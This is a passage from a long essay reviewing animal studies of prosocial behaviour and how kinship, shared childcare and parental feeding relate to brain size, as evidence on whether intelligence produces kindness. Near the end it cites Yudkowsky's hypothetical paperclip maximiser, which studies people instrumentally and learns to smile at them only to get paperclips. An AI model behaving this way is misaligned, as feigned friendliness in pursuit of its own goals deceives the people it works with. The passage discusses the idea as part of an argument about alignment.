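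Rats do not free every trapped rat. In *Pro-social behavior in rats is modulated by social experience* (2014), Ben-Ami Bartal, Rodgers and colleagues found that rats freed strangers of their own strain, but freed rats of another strain only if they had lived with the trapped rat or another of its strain. In *Third-party punishment-like behavior in a rat model*, no rat freed an unfamiliar male within five minutes. That was a short test, since rats in the 2011 study took about a week to learn the task, although the door in this test was easier to push. Empathy and loneliness may also not be the only motives. *Rescue-like Behaviour in Mice* attributes similar acts in mice to their interest in the device that holds the other mouse.

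Blystad, Andersen and Johansen (2019), in *Female rats release a trapped cagemate*, taught rats to open the door before the test, which removed some of the puzzle-solving. These rats still opened it more often and sooner when a cagemate was behind it than when nothing was. The cagemate clearly matters to the free rat, but it is less clear whether the cagemate's welfare does. The most reasonable guess is that rats have mixed motives.

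### Mice and unconscious companions

In early 2025, three research teams reported that mice try to rouse unconscious companions. One of the reports is *Reviving-like prosocial behavior in response to unconscious or dead conspecifics in rodents* (Sun, Zhang and colleagues, 2025). The mice sniffed and groomed an anaesthetised companion, then became rougher. According to ScienceAlert, they pulled its tongue out of its mouth in half the cases, and mice treated this way were walking again well before those left alone. When experimenters put an object in the unconscious mouse's mouth, the other mouse removed it 80% of the time, but it ignored objects in the rectum or genitals.

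Cao, Liu and colleagues (2025), in *Rescue-like behavior in a bystander mouse toward anesthetized conspecifics promotes arousal*, traced the anesthetized mice's quicker waking to a connection between the tongue and the brain. Sun, Wu and Hong (2025), in *A neural basis for prosocial behavior toward unresponsive individuals*, looked for the brain activity behind the helper's response.

As a rescuer would, the mice did this to unconscious companions but not to sleeping ones, and they cleared the mouth but not the rectum. They also did it to dead mice, though, which gained nothing. They may not be able to tell the difference, or they may be responding to a body that doesn't react in the usual way, without any idea of reviving it. In *Interpreting mouse's intention from analysis of prosocial behavior* (2025), Arakawa warns against describing the result in human terms. The behaviour is prosocial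 because it clearly benefits the unconscious mouse. But it is weaker evidence of concern than the rat experiments, because the helpers gave up little and were not offered an easier way to relieve any distress of their own.

### Ravens, elephants and voles that console

The primatologist Frans de Waal first drew attention to consolation when he described chimpanzee bystanders comforting the losers of fights. Observers have since reported ravens sitting beside and preening companions after a conflict, and elephants touching distressed herd members with their trunks. Newen and colleagues rate consolation as strongly present in the crow family and call the evidence convincing. They give rats and mice the same rating on weaker evidence, and give dogs and wolves a lower one. It would be odd for rats to rate higher than dogs if intelligence were the main cause of consolation.

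Watching animals after a fight can show who approaches whom and whether the victim then calms down, but it can't easily show what the consoler wants. A raven might approach a defeated companion to calm itself, to keep a useful ally, or to stop the companion from lashing out at it.

Experimenters have more control over prairie voles, small rodents that form lifelong pairs. In a study that Monsó and Andrews describe, researchers separated a pair and either left one vole alone or gave it mild electric shocks after a tone. When the pair reunited, the unharmed vole groomed its partner sooner and for longer if the partner had been shocked, and the grooming made the shocked vole less anxious. The unharmed vole had not seen the shocks, so it must have detected something about its partner's state. A drug that blocks oxytocin, a hormone that also plays a part in human empathy, eliminated the response.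 This is clearer evidence of consolation than there is for elephants, even though prairie voles are not known for their intelligence.

### Grey parrots passing tokens

The biologists Désirée Brucks and Auguste von Bayern published an experiment on parrots in 2020. They taught the birds to exchange tokens for food, then put two in neighbouring compartments. One bird had ten tokens but couldn't reach the experimenter, while its partner could reach the experimenter but had no tokens. The first bird could pass tokens to its partner but got no food for doing so. The experimenters then swapped the roles, as they explain in The Conversation's *African grey parrots help each other in times of need*.

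Eight grey parrots helped without any prompting, according to Makowski in *Image of the Day*. Some parrots might just enjoy pushing things through a hole, so Brucks and von Bayern also ran controls. *Recent developments in parrot cognition* describes one control in which the neighbouring compartment was empty and another in which the partner was present but could not trade. Measured against these controls, the grey parrots helped one another, but blue-headed macaws did not in the same test.

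The grey parrots gave more tokens to partners that had given them more, which makes their giving weaker evidence of concern. *Grey parrots show altruistic food-sharing behavior in the lab* (2020), a post on the blog Why Evolution Is True, suggests that this may be reciprocal altruism, in which an animal helps because the favour tends to be returned. An animal that helps only for this reason has an instrumental goal. Vyawahare reports in *Polly share a cracker* (2020) that Brucks next wanted to find out whether the parrots understand that their partner needs help, whether empathy is involved, or whether they are just responding to signals in the partner's behaviour.

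The same species did worse in a different test. In *Assessing African grey parrots' prosocial tendencies in a token choice paradigm*, Krasheninnikova, Brucks and colleagues (2019) let eight grey parrots choose between a token that earned food only for the chooser and one that also earned food for a partner. When one bird did all the choosing, it did not favour the token that fed both.

### Apes, monkeys and birds that did not give

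If concern for others came with intelligence, great apes should be among the most generous animals. Amici, Visalberghi and Call (2014), in *Lack of prosociality in great apes, capuchin monkeys and spider monkeys*, gave 50 animals the chance to feed a companion at no loss to themselves: 12 chimpanzees, 9 bonobos, 7 gorillas, 5 orangutans, 10 capuchins and 7 spider monkeys. They tested only pairs that got on well, which should have made generosity easier to find.

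In the main test, the animal could pull one of two platforms towards itself. Both carried the same food for the puller, but one also sent food to the room next door. That room held a companion in half of the sessions and was empty in the other half. An animal that cared about its companion would choose the platform that fed both rooms more often when the companion was there, but overall the animals did not. With a companion present, they chose it in 27% of trials when the shares were equal and in 24% when the companion would have received three pieces.

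In both of these set-ups, the animals as a whole chose the generous platform even less often with a companion there than without one. Some may have been keeping their distance rather than acting out of spite, because they had to move closer to their neighbour to pull that platform. When the experimenters turned the handles so that neither choice brought the animals closer, the difference disappeared. The animals were then indifferent, choosing the generous platform 23% of the time. Gorillas seemed generous in the equal-shares version, but not in the other two.

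All the species except the spider monkeys also took a token test like the one for grey parrots, and picked the generous token 49.5% of the time, which is about chance. This is little evidence about kindness, because most of the animals didn't understand the test. When Amici and colleagues let each animal use both rooms, so that the generous token would earn it twice as much food, it still failed to favour that token in 45 of the 55 pairings. In the other ten, the animals showed no extra generosity towards a companion.

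Earlier studies using the token test found that female capuchins and chimpanzees preferred the generous token. Amici and colleagues object that the capuchin study had no sessions without a partner, and that the chimpanzee study always ran those sessions last. When they looked only at their own animals that had sessions with a partner first, they also found an apparent preference for giving, at 56%, so the order of the sessions can make animals seem generous.

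An animal that won't hand out food may still help in other ways. *Individual Goffin's cockatoos (Cacatua goffiniana) show flexible targeted helping* reviews a series of tests in which chimpanzees passed a partner the tool it needed more often than chance would predict, and did better when they could see into the partner's compartment. *The nature of prosociality in chimpanzees* adds that bonobos open doors so that others can feed beside them, although they don't actively share food in choice tests. Food may be a special case, because apes so often compete for it. Benozio, House and Tomasello (2023), in *Apes reciprocate food positively and negatively*, also found no spontaneous exchange of food among chimpanzees and bonobos. The apes did return food when they believed the other had given it to them on purpose, but this kind of reciprocity doesn't require concern.

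The evidence on capuchins is just as unclear. Drayton and Santos (2014), in *Insights into Intraspecies Variation in Primate Prosocial Behavior*, found that capuchins did not use a touchscreen to deliver food to a partner, but also that they barely understood the screen. *The proximate regulation of prosocial behaviour* describes another experiment, in which capuchins handed tokens to a neighbour but also pushed them through when no neighbour was there. *Does Knowledge of the Partner's Need Affect Food Sharing* describes a test in which capuchins shared less with a companion they had just seen eating. They may have judged that the companion needed less, or the companion may have shown less interest in the food.

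Tests on birds have had similarly disappointing results. Keas, large parrots from New Zealand, made generous choices in a test of this kind, but *Recent developments in parrot cognition* reports that they did not seem to understand what their choices did, so the result is not good evidence of concern. *Carrion Crows and Azure-Winged Magpies Show No Prosocial Tendencies* reports a failure in a token test, yet Newen and colleagues cite other work in which azure-winged magpies readily provided food for others, and in which females shared even their favourite food with a bird that had none. The difference probably comes from the tests rather than from the magpies' nature.

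### Fairness

Results on fairness also conflict. Monsó and Andrews note that one research group found that animals recognise a norm of fairness and another found that they do not. In *Normative Practices of Other Animals*, Vincent, Ring and Andrews mention a common example in favour, which is that capuchins protest when they receive worse food than a companion for the same task. But the monkeys may only want the better food for themselves. It would be clearer evidence of concern for others if they also objected to receiving better food than their companion.

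*Aversion to violation of expectations* (2012) examined how dominant apes and monkeys responded when they received more food than a partner, the same amount, or less. When they received more, all the species stayed near the food to a similar degree, which may mean that they accepted the arrangement. When dominant capuchins received the same or less, they kept further from the food than other species did, perhaps because they expected a bigger share. If so, these capuchins had expectations about who should get what, and an equal split violated those expectations.

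Grey parrots and their relatives tolerate unequal rewards fairly well. In the Max Planck Society's *Prosocial and tolerant parrots help others to obtain food*, von Bayern suggests that this is because a parrot stays with one partner for life, so it matters little which of the two gets more on a given day. If so, an animal can be a good partner without caring about fairness, and objecting to unequal shares is a poor sign of concern for others.

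### How many times concern evolved

Even if ten mammal species show concern for others, that concern may have evolved only once, just as wings evolved only once in bats. The common ancestor of mammals, which was probably not very intelligent, may already have had brain circuits that made it respond to another's distress, and its descendants may have kept them.

In National Geographic's *Empathic rats spring each other from jail*, de Waal suggests that apes, elephants, dolphins and rats all use ancient circuits that began with mothers caring for their young. The role of oxytocin in both voles and humans fits his view. The rats' behavior does too, because the more widely a trait is spread among mammals, the simpler it is to suppose that they inherited it from a common ancestor.

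Shared circuits don't show how many times concern for others evolved. A mother rat that responds to her squeaking pup is doing something much simpler than an elephant that comforts another adult. Mammals may have inherited the response to distressed young from a common ancestor, and several lineages may then have separately extended it to adults, using the same hormone each time.

Birds are a more independent case because their line split from that of mammals more than 300 million years ago and they lack the mammalian brain's layered cortex. Newen and colleagues still find quite similar profiles in the crow family and in dogs and wolves. They attribute this to convergent evolution, especially because both groups include social species. Crows and parrots are much more closely related to each other than either is to mammals, so concern for others might have evolved once in their shared ancestor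 or separately in each group.

A rough minimum and maximum for the animals discussed here would be:

| | Low count | High count |
|---|---|---|
| Mammals | 1, if an early mammal had concern for others and its descendants inherited it | 5, if apes, rodents, the dog family, elephants, and whales and dolphins each gained it separately |
| Birds | 1, if parrots and the crow family inherited it from a shared ancestor | 2, if each gained it separately |
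| Total | 2 | 7 |

Both totals assume that the animals really have concern for others. Someone who thinks that grey parrots only trade favours and ravens only calm themselves would remove the birds. The high count also relies on thin evidence for some groups. Vincent and colleagues cite cases of whales capsizing hunting boats when companions were injured, but nobody can repeat this with controls. Splitting the groups further could raise the count above seven, since grey parrots passed tokens and macaws did not. That would be risky, because the same species of magpie can look generous in one test and not in another.

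The low count for mammals seems closer to the truth for the basic response to another's distress, because that response appears in animals as different as voles and apes. A higher count may be right for targeted help, which requires an animal to work out what another needs. Even the high count of seven origins supports the argument from animals less than it seems to, because two of the seven are in rodents and the dog family, which are not the usual examples of high intelligence. That leaves at most five in the especially intelligent lineages, and how much those five should change anyone's belief depends partly on what else they have in common.

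### Which animals and which acts researchers study

Scientists have looked for kindness mostly in animals famous for being clever. Monsó and Andrews call apes, corvids, cetaceans and elephants the "usual suspects" of this research. If scientists concentrate on clever species, they will find most of their examples of kindness there, whether or not intelligence has anything to do with kindness.

Rodents are the main exception to this bias, partly because they are cheap and convenient to keep in laboratories. Researchers have found rats opening doors for trapped companions, voles grooming partners that had been shocked, and mice pulling the tongues of unconscious companions. This suggests that other less celebrated animals might do similar things if anyone tested them. The tests can make the bias worse, because an animal that would help others may look selfish if it can't understand tokens or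 sliding platforms.

The second bias is in the acts that researchers choose to study. Vincent and colleagues observe that work on animal morality concentrates on behaviour we would praise in humans, such as comforting and sharing, and that norms can also lead to harm. For example, chimpanzees sometimes destroy food that another chimpanzee has stolen, which looks more like punishment than sympathy. They also band together to kill members of neighbouring groups.

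These attacks don't undermine the evidence that chimpanzees console one another, since an animal can be kind to its friends and vicious to strangers, as people often are. But they do matter to the claim that intelligence tends to make animals kinder. A list of kind acts can't show whether clever animals are kinder overall, because the same animals might also be crueller. Researchers would have to record both helping and harming in the same species, and compare them with less clever animals watched just as closely.

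## Testing whether kinship, parental care and group living explain the pattern

Defenders of the orthogonality thesis attribute the kindness of intelligent animals to kinship, parental care and group living. Evolutionary theory gives good reasons to think these factors could fully explain it, and a few research teams have tested how well they predict helping.

### Helping relatives

In 1964 the biologist W. D. Hamilton worked out when natural selection favours helping a relative. His rule is that an inherited tendency to help will spread if

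rB > C

Here C is the number of offspring the helper loses by helping, B is the number of extra offspring the recipient gains, and r is their relatedness. Relatedness is roughly the chance that the recipient carries the same copy of a given gene because both animals inherited it from a recent ancestor. For full siblings it is 1/2, since a parent who gave one sibling a gene had an even chance of giving the same copy to the other. For first cousins it is 1/8. The gene must have come from the helper's parent on the shared side of the family (1/2), that parent's sibling must also have it (1/2), and the sibling must have passed it to the cousin (1/2).

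Suppose a vole guards her sister's nest, and as a result she raises two fewer pups and her sister raises five more. Then rB is 1/2 × 5, or 2.5, which is more than 2, so the tendency to guard a sister's nest will spread. If she guards a cousin's nest with the same results, rB is only 5/8 and the tendency will die out. The cousin would have to raise more than 16 extra pups for it to spread.

The rule doesn't refer to intelligence. The vole doesn't have to do the sum, or even know who her relatives are, because if they live nearby, a tendency to help neighbours will mostly benefit them. Sterile worker ants have brains smaller than a pinhead, yet they spend their lives raising their mother's young. A tendency to help neighbours can also benefit outsiders. Burkart, Allon and colleagues (2014), in *The evolutionary origin of human hyper-cooperation*, point out that unrelated animals that join a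 family group in which everyone helps with the young often behave just as the related helpers do.

Kin selection explains why a helpful tendency spread, but as *Subadult ravens generally don't transfer valuable tokens to conspecifics* notes, it doesn't explain what motivates the helper. A father loves his daughter partly because of natural selection, but he still wants her to be happy for her own sake. According to *The Role of Ontogeny in the Evolution of Human Cooperation*, the anthropologist Sarah Blaffer Hrdy similarly argued that animals that help raise others' young must have some motive to help, even if kin selection is the reason they have it.

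### Exchange and dependence

Animals also help unrelated companions, sometimes because those companions tend to return the help. In the simplest models, a habit of helping only those who help in return can survive among cheats if w > C/B, where w is the chance that the two animals will meet again, C is what the helper loses and B is what the recipient gains. If a monkey loses one unit by grooming a partner who gains four, w must be above 1/4.

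Reciprocity requires more cognitive ability than kin selection does, because an animal has to recognise its partners and remember how they behaved. It may also be a less dependable source of cooperation. *Super-additive cooperation* (Efferson, Bernhard and colleagues, 2024) uses models and an experiment to argue that repeated interactions do not reliably support cooperation because of "ambiguous reciprocity", a class of strategies that earlier models generally ignored.

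When primates do trade favours, touch seems to matter more than calculation. *Social interdependencies*, a 2026 preprint by van Schaik, Brügger and Burkart, draws on a review in which primates returned favours in about 73% of grooming studies but only 38% of token experiments. There were too few studies to rule out chance (p = 0.17), and many animals find tokens hard to understand. But the preprint's explanation for the gap, that touch releases oxytocin, is plausible. Wild chimpanzees' oxytocin rises after they groom or are groomed by a close companion, but not after grooming with anyone else.

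Natural selection can favour helping a partner the helper depends on, even if the partner never returns that particular help. If two monkeys defend each other in fights, the death of one leaves the other exposed, so each benefits from keeping the other alive. This resembles Hamilton's rule, with the helper's stake in its partner replacing relatedness.

Van Schaik and colleagues base a history of morality on this idea. In their account, parents first evolved an urge to care for their young. The same hormones and motives later bonded animals to adult relatives, then to unrelated mates and friends, and in humans to whole communities. Some of their evidence comes from six species of African mole-rat, where oxytocin levels are low in the solitary species and high in those that live in ant-like colonies.

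If this account is right, concern should stop roughly where dependence stops, and in monkeys and apes it mostly does. When a male attacks an infant, most of the group usually erupts in protest, perhaps because members' own infants could be next. But van Schaik and colleagues know of no reports of group members reacting when a female abuses an infant. Intelligence does not obviously explain why they would show concern in one case and not the other.

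They call their view a slight amendment to Darwin's, because they think a simple sense of obligation is much older than near-human intellect. In their account, language later allowed humans to turn that sense of obligation into general rules.

### Care for offspring, extended to others

In 2013, the psychologist Stephanie Preston set out a more detailed theory of how parental care became help for others. It starts from the behaviour of rats. A female rat that has never had pups tends to avoid them, but after giving birth she approaches pups and carries them to safety, including pups that are not her own. Spending time around pups has the same effect, even on males. *Stress leads to prosocial action in immediate need situations* describes the brain circuits responsible, which largely overlap with those for motivation and reward and depend on oxytocin and the hormones of pregnancy.

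Preston proposed that the same circuits lead people to help strangers. Someone who jumps into icy water to save a drowning man would be responding much as a mother rat responds to a stranded pup. In *Altruistic responses to the most vulnerable involve sensorimotor processes*, the urge to help extends to anyone who is vulnerable and distressed, as a newborn is, and who needs immediate help that the observer can give. This would explain why a child crying alone on the pavement stops more passers-by than a poster about hungry children.

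Since all mammal mothers nurse their young, the theory predicts that rats and voles will be helpful, which is hard to explain by intelligence. But the theory can't show that the rats care about each other. *Neural correlates of adversity-overcoming pup rescue behavior in female mice* (Prokofeva, Shibamiya and colleagues, 2026) mentions another possible selfish motive, preparing for a threat. Overlapping brain circuits are also fairly weak evidence, because reward circuits take part in eating and gambling too.

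### Screening off

A third factor screens off one factor from another if the correlation between them disappears once we know the third. For example, primary-school children with bigger feet read better, because older children have bigger feet and have had more lessons. Age screens off foot size from reading, since among seven-year-olds, those with big feet read no better than the rest.

We would apply this to animals by comparing species with similar family lives. If the more intelligent species still help more, intelligence may contribute something of its own. If they don't, family life screens off intelligence, and we no longer need intelligence to explain why some species are more helpful than others.

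Screening off doesn't show what caused what. Suppose intelligence made animals devoted parents, and devoted parenting made them kind. Parenting would then screen off intelligence, even though intelligence was the original cause. We therefore also need to know whether intelligence or devoted parenting came first.

### Fifteen primate species and a sliding board

Burkart and colleagues ran the broadest test among primates. They gave the same task to 24 groups from 15 species, including lemurs, monkeys, chimpanzees and three groups of kindergarten children in Zurich. They placed a board with a food bowl on sloping rails outside the cage. An animal could pull the board closer by a handle, but the board slid back as soon as the animal let go. The bowl was too far from the handle for the puller to reach, so pulling could only feed others.

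Each group had five sessions of 70 trials. For each species, the researchers used the last two sessions to calculate the percentage of trials in which one animal delivered food to another. They counted only deliveries by animals that had pulled significantly more often when the bowl held food than when it was empty. Then they looked for features of the species that predicted this percentage.

The best predictor was allomaternal care, or care of the young by individuals other than the mother. The table shows how much worse the other predictors scored on the AICc, a measure of how well a statistical model fits the data, with a penalty for complexity. Statisticians usually treat a gap of more than 10 as very strong evidence against the model with the worse score.

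| Predictor | Gap behind allomaternal care, without humans | Gap with humans included |
|---|---|---|
| Pair bonds | 16.0 | 19.2 |
| Social tolerance (how evenly a group shares access to food) | 18.4 | 20.8 |
| Brain size | 19.9 | 29.3 |
| Strong bonds between females | 20.5 | 24.3 |
| Cooperative hunting | 23.6 | 29.4 |
| Strong bonds between males | 23.8 | 29.4 |

A gap of 19.9 means the data favour the care model over the brain-size model by a factor of e^(19.9/2), or about 21,000. Taking that number literally would be unwise, because the calculation assumes the model is otherwise right and each species' score is typical of the species.

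The brain-size result also fits poorly with the argument from animals, because the nonhuman species with larger brains gave slightly less. This weak effect disappeared when Burkart and colleagues included allomaternal care in the same model, so care statistically accounts for the negative correlation between brain size and generosity. The children gave about as much as the pattern in other primates would predict for a species in which many people help to raise each child.

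*Exploring the drivers of inter- and intraspecific differences in prosociality* (Brucks, Dam and colleagues, 2025) lists delivery rates from this kind of task. Marmosets, which have small brains and share childcare, delivered food in 60.9% of trials, compared with 3.1% for capuchins and 2.0% for bonobos. *Adult bonobos show no prosociality* also found no generosity in this task or in a choice test. Bonobos are among the most intelligent animals, and mothers raise their young almost alone.

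The result depends on very few species, however. The only nonhuman primates in the sample with extensive shared care are the common marmoset, the cotton-top tamarin and the golden-headed lion tamarin. All three are callitrichids, a family of small South American monkeys, and they probably inherited shared care from a common ancestor. Counting humans, shared care would then have evolved independently twice in the sample. Burkart and colleagues allowed for common ancestry in their statistics, but no correction can rule out that some other trait of callitrichids made them generous. *Data simulations of Burkart et al. 2014* (2021) also points out that 11 of the 15 species had only one group in the study. One unusually generous or greedy group could have misrepresented its whole species.

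Comparisons within a species help a little, because its members are all roughly equal in intelligence. Male marmosets help with infants more consistently than females do. *Opposite effects of male and female helpers on social tolerance* reports that groups with a higher proportion of males among their helpers were more generous in tests. Experience of rearing infants was also associated with more giving in males, though it tended to be associated with less in females. We would expect this if care for infants and generosity have a common source, but males and females differ in other ways too.

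The task also tests only unprompted giving. Burkart and colleagues accept that great apes may help when another animal signals a need, as when chimpanzees hand over tools. Intelligence might matter more for that kind of help, or for comforting a companion after a fight, but the sliding-board test couldn't detect such an effect. Shared care also isn't the only explanation for generosity. Brucks and colleagues describe Japanese macaques as prosocial although they don't breed cooperatively, and suggest that dependence on particular allies may be the reason. In the sliding-board test, Japanese macaques delivered food only seven times in the last two sessions, and six of those deliveries involved the young daughter of the dominant female.

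### Crows, magpies and parrots

Birds are a useful check because their shared care evolved separately from that of monkeys. Shared care is fairly rare in primates, and *Critical issues in experimental studies of prosociality in non-human species* recommends testing the idea in other animals. In *Sex-specific effects of cooperative breeding and colonial nesting on prosociality in corvids*, Horn, Bugnyar and colleagues (2020) adapted the task for 72 birds from eight species of the crow family, in 11 groups. A bird that landed on a perch tipped a seesaw, which brought food within reach of the others but not itself.

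Only two of the species, azure-winged magpies and carrion crows, breed cooperatively. The magpies delivered 98% of the food in one group and 64% in the other, and the carrion crows delivered 57%. Jackdaws delivered 33%, ravens 21%, large-billed crows 16%, rooks 2% and Siberian jays nothing. The New Caledonian crows, which are famous for making tools, delivered 70% in one group and nothing in another. A single juvenile provided 95% of the food delivered in the first group, and the second group had only two birds. Horn, Scheer and colleagues (2016) had already found, in *Proactive prosociality in a cooperatively breeding corvid, the azure-winged magpie (Cyanopica cyana)*, that the magpies delivered food without any cues from the others.

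In a model that allowed for common ancestry, cooperative breeding added about 10 landings on the perch per bird. The 95% interval ran from 0.1 to 19.9, so the true effect could be large or close to zero. The effect came mostly from females. Males from species that nest in colonies made about 15 more landings than males from species that defend a territory, with a standard error of 4.5 landings.

The result for colonies also fits the self-domestication hypothesis. *Prosociality in a despotic society* describes it as a process in which selection against aggression made some animals more tolerant, with helpfulness as a by-product. Birds that live a few feet apart need to tolerate each other, regardless of who feeds the chicks. This hypothesis also attributes helpfulness to how the animals live rather than to how clever they are.

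The corvid results are less secure than the primate ones. Horn and colleagues repeated the main analysis eight times, leaving out a different species each time. The importance of cooperative breeding became marginal without the large-billed crows, and the model stopped being reliable without the jackdaws. The analysis of females alone gave the same answer in only two of eight repeats. Only 12 birds landed clearly more often when they could feed others than in either control condition, and among those 12, the difference in landings between cooperative breeders and the rest was not statistically significant.

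Horn and colleagues did not compare cooperative breeding with brain size, so their study can't show that intelligence stops predicting generosity once cooperative breeding is accounted for. They see no reason to think that the less generous species are less intelligent, though, and a ranking of these birds by generosity would probably look little like a ranking by intelligence. They also couldn't test the effect of kinship, because they didn't know which birds were related in about half of the groups.

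Brucks and colleagues were able to test the effect of kinship in four parrot species, with one captive group of each. Unrelated parrots fed each other more than relatives did. This is not strong evidence against kin selection, because it may reflect the small groups, in which birds had few possible mates to choose from. Kin selection also doesn't imply that every helpful act goes to a relative, since a tendency to help that evolved among relatives can continue among unrelated animals in a zoo.

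Eclectus parrots, the only cooperative breeders of the four species, delivered 98% of the food. Blue-headed macaws delivered 94% and galahs 78%. African grey parrots delivered 25%, but reached 82.5% when the researchers repeated the test some weeks later. The effect of cooperative breeding was not statistically significant (p = 0.091), and with only one cooperatively breeding species, nobody could separate that effect from the effects of the species' other features. Territorial parrots landed more often than the colonial galahs, the reverse of what Horn and colleagues found in male corvids. The macaws also delivered a larger share of the food than the greys, although only the greys had helped in the earlier token test.

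Two eclectus parrots and two galahs found a way to get their own food sooner. The bird on the perch was fed every sixth trial, so these four stepped on the perch repeatedly in trials without food to end them early. When Brucks and colleagues excluded these birds, the overall results were similar, but the eclectus delivery rate over all sessions fell from 99% to 49%. In this case, at least, cleverness made some birds look more generous than they may have been.

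In these tests, cooperative breeders from about five independent origins of shared care all gave a good deal: callitrichids, humans, azure-winged magpies, carrion crows and eclectus parrots. Other tests support the hypothesis less well. Horn and colleagues mention that meerkats, which also breed cooperatively, showed no generosity in an earlier experiment. Shared care is therefore a promising predictor of unprompted giving, but far from a universal one. Brain size is a worse predictor. The argument from animals depends on larger-brained species giving more, but the one study that tested this directly found the opposite.

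### Parents who pay for brains

Intelligent animals tend to have attentive parents, and this may be because brains need so much energy. A brain uses a great deal of energy for its weight and can't safely use less when food is short. Young animals struggle to meet this need themselves, because their brains already use a lot of energy before they have learned the skills to get enough food. Van Schaik, Song and colleagues (2023), in *Extended parental provisioning and variation in vertebrate brain sizes*, argue that large brains could evolve only where parents supplied the energy. If so, parental care allowed intelligence to evolve, which could explain why the two occur together even if intelligence did not produce the care.

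In the largest test, Griesser and colleagues (2023) compared 1,176 bird species by how much energy parents put into raising their young (Max Planck Institute of Animal Behavior, *Clever birds need caring parents*, 2023). Van Schaik and colleagues report that longer parental feeding evolved together with larger brains. Birds whose chicks find their own food from the start, as ducklings do, have smaller brains for their size. Once Griesser's team accounted for parental feeding, group size and the length of social bonds were almost unrelated to brain size.

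Griesser's team also looked at whether brain size or parental care changed first. Team member Szymon Drobniak told the Jagiellonian University that brain size in birds started to change only after parental care had changed significantly. This is evidence against the idea that intelligence made birds devoted parents, though reconstructing the order of events over millions of years involves a lot of inference.

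Some sharks and their relatives nourish their young beyond what the egg yolk provides. Van Schaik and colleagues report that these species have larger brains for their body size than those that rely on yolk alone, at least among species weighing up to 100 kg. Nourishing an embryo doesn't require affection for it, so this preliminary finding suggests that the extra food matters to brain size with or without affection.

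Hrdy applied a similar idea to human ancestors in her 2009 book *Mothers and Others*, arguing that mothers could not have raised such needy, slow-growing children alone. *The emergence of emotionally modern humans* likewise holds that apes with human life histories could not have evolved unless others helped mothers care for and feed their children.

Burkart, Cerrito and colleagues (2025), in *Cooperative Breeding as a Likely Early Catalyst of Human Evolution*, explain how birth rates limit brain size. Larger brains take longer to grow and lengthen the time between births, so beyond a certain brain size a population has too few births to replace its deaths. They cite an estimate of about 665 cubic centimetres for this limit in primates without helpers to care for the young. Female gorillas have brains of about 434 cubic centimetres, while modern humans have brains of 1,213. Helpers enabled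 humans to exceed the limit by letting mothers wean their babies early and have another child while the last one still needed care. Evidence from fossil teeth suggests that earlier weaning and shared care came before the largest human brains. The paper acknowledges that these traits reinforced one another, which makes it hard to establish what started the process.

The food-sharing tests and the brain studies concern different kinds of care. Parental feeding predicts brain size in birds, but the number of carers doesn't. The number of helpers matters more for generosity, at least in primates. Chimpanzee mothers nurse their infants for years with little help, and chimpanzees have large brains but are not especially generous with food. Marmosets have small brains and many helpers, and they are generous. Across mammals, however, help from fathers and others is associated with larger brains,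 so the two kinds of care are not entirely separate. A complete test of screening off would require measuring parental feeding, intelligence and concern for others in the same animals, which neither Burkart's team nor Griesser's did.

Even so, the need for energy would explain why so many intelligent animals belong to lineages with devoted parents, and their concern for others may also have begun with parental care. This explanation doesn't apply to a computer, because it gets its energy from the electrical grid and doesn't depend on being cared for.

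### Whether group living made animals clever

Defenders of the argument from animals can reply that intelligence and social life are too closely connected to separate in this way. According to the social brain hypothesis, living in a complicated group selects for larger brains, because an animal must keep track of friends, rivals and favours owed. Greater intelligence might in turn let animals live in more complicated groups. If so, comparing only species with similar social lives could hide a real effect of intelligence, much as comparing only people with the same job would hide some of the effect of education on income.

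The statistical worry is a good one. Van Schaik and colleagues themselves say that most methods for comparing species assume that causes run in one direction, while brain size probably both responds to an animal's way of life and changes it. They also suggest that social factors may have dropped out of the bird analysis partly because parental feeding is easier to measure precisely. Burkart and colleagues (2014) believe that kindness helped make humans more intelligent. In their view, shared childcare made an already clever ape more generous, which led to shared plans, language and teaching, and these made people cleverer still.

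The evidence that group living makes animals clever is weaker than the social brain hypothesis suggests, at least for birds. Hardie and Cooney (2022), in *Sociality, ecology and developmental constraints predict variation in brain size across birds*, compared 1,886 species. Brain size depended strongly on how developed the chicks are at hatching and on how the birds find food. Social bonds and territorial behaviour also affected it, but not in the direction the hypothesis predicts.

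Even if group living does make animals clever, the reply doesn't show that intelligence itself makes them kind. Group living would have caused both traits, and a mind that became intelligent in some other way would have no particular reason to be kind. The two would be inseparable only if group living were the only way to become intelligent. Octopuses suggest that it isn't, since they are clever and mostly solitary.

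## Asking whether intelligence alone could produce concern for others

Even if family life explains most of the kindness in animals, intelligence might also contribute. To show that it does, defenders of the argument from animals need a mechanism by which a mind that gets better at predicting and planning comes to want others to do well for their own sake. Writers have suggested at least four. A clever animal might understand others by imagining itself in their place, and come to care about them as a result. Its feelings about its own welfare might extend to theirs. It might foresee that cooperation will benefit it, or it might conclude by reasoning that its own interests matter no more than anyone else's.

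### Imagining oneself in another's place

Yudkowsky's *Sympathetic Minds* (2009) describes how people predict one another without the kind of simple rules that predict how a stone will fall. Because one human brain works much like another, a person can imagine being in an angry neighbour's position and use his own reaction to predict the neighbour's. Yudkowsky calls this empathy. He reserves the word sympathy for the further response of hurting when somebody else hurts and smiling when they smile.

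People can understand how others feel without caring about them. A poker player may imagine how nervous his opponent is and use that knowledge to bluff him. Empathy in this narrow sense makes someone better at both helping and cheating others.

Yudkowsky thinks sympathy evolved first among relatives and then among allies. An animal that winces when its brother winces will help him in many kinds of trouble, without needing a separate instinct for each. He suggests that sympathy was a short step from empathy because the machinery for mirroring others already existed. On this account, intelligence may have supplied some of that machinery, but the motive to help evolved because helping relatives and allies was beneficial.

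A different kind of mind, such as a computer, might not need the shortcut. It could build a separate model of a person, perhaps one that works quite differently from its own reasoning, and keep the results apart from its own goals. Yudkowsky's example is a paperclip maximiser that still depends on people to get its paperclips. It would study them as we might study a machine with levers, and it might learn to smile at them because smiling helps it get paperclips.

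A machine with limited computing power might still use less of it by reusing its own machinery than by building a second model from scratch. Senadeera, Karimpanal George and colleagues designed a method called EMOTE that does something like this. It uses the learning agent's own values to estimate another agent's goals, so that an agent attracted to green balls can recognise that another agent is attracted to red ones in the same way. The first agent could use that estimate to leave the red balls alone, or to get to them first.

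### Spillover from self to others

Beren Millidge (2023), in *Empathy as a natural consequence of learnt reward models*, proposed a more direct route from learning to caring. He argues that empathy did not have to evolve for its social benefits, because it follows from the way mammals and birds learn:

1. An animal's brain builds a detailed model of the world from experience.
2. A few built-in signals, such as pain and the taste of food, tell the animal how well it is doing. These signals are entirely about the animal itself.
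3. The signals arrive only in situations that the animal actually meets. To plan ahead, it also has to learn to estimate how rewarding other situations would be.
4. The estimate tends to give similar values to situations that the brain represents in similar ways.
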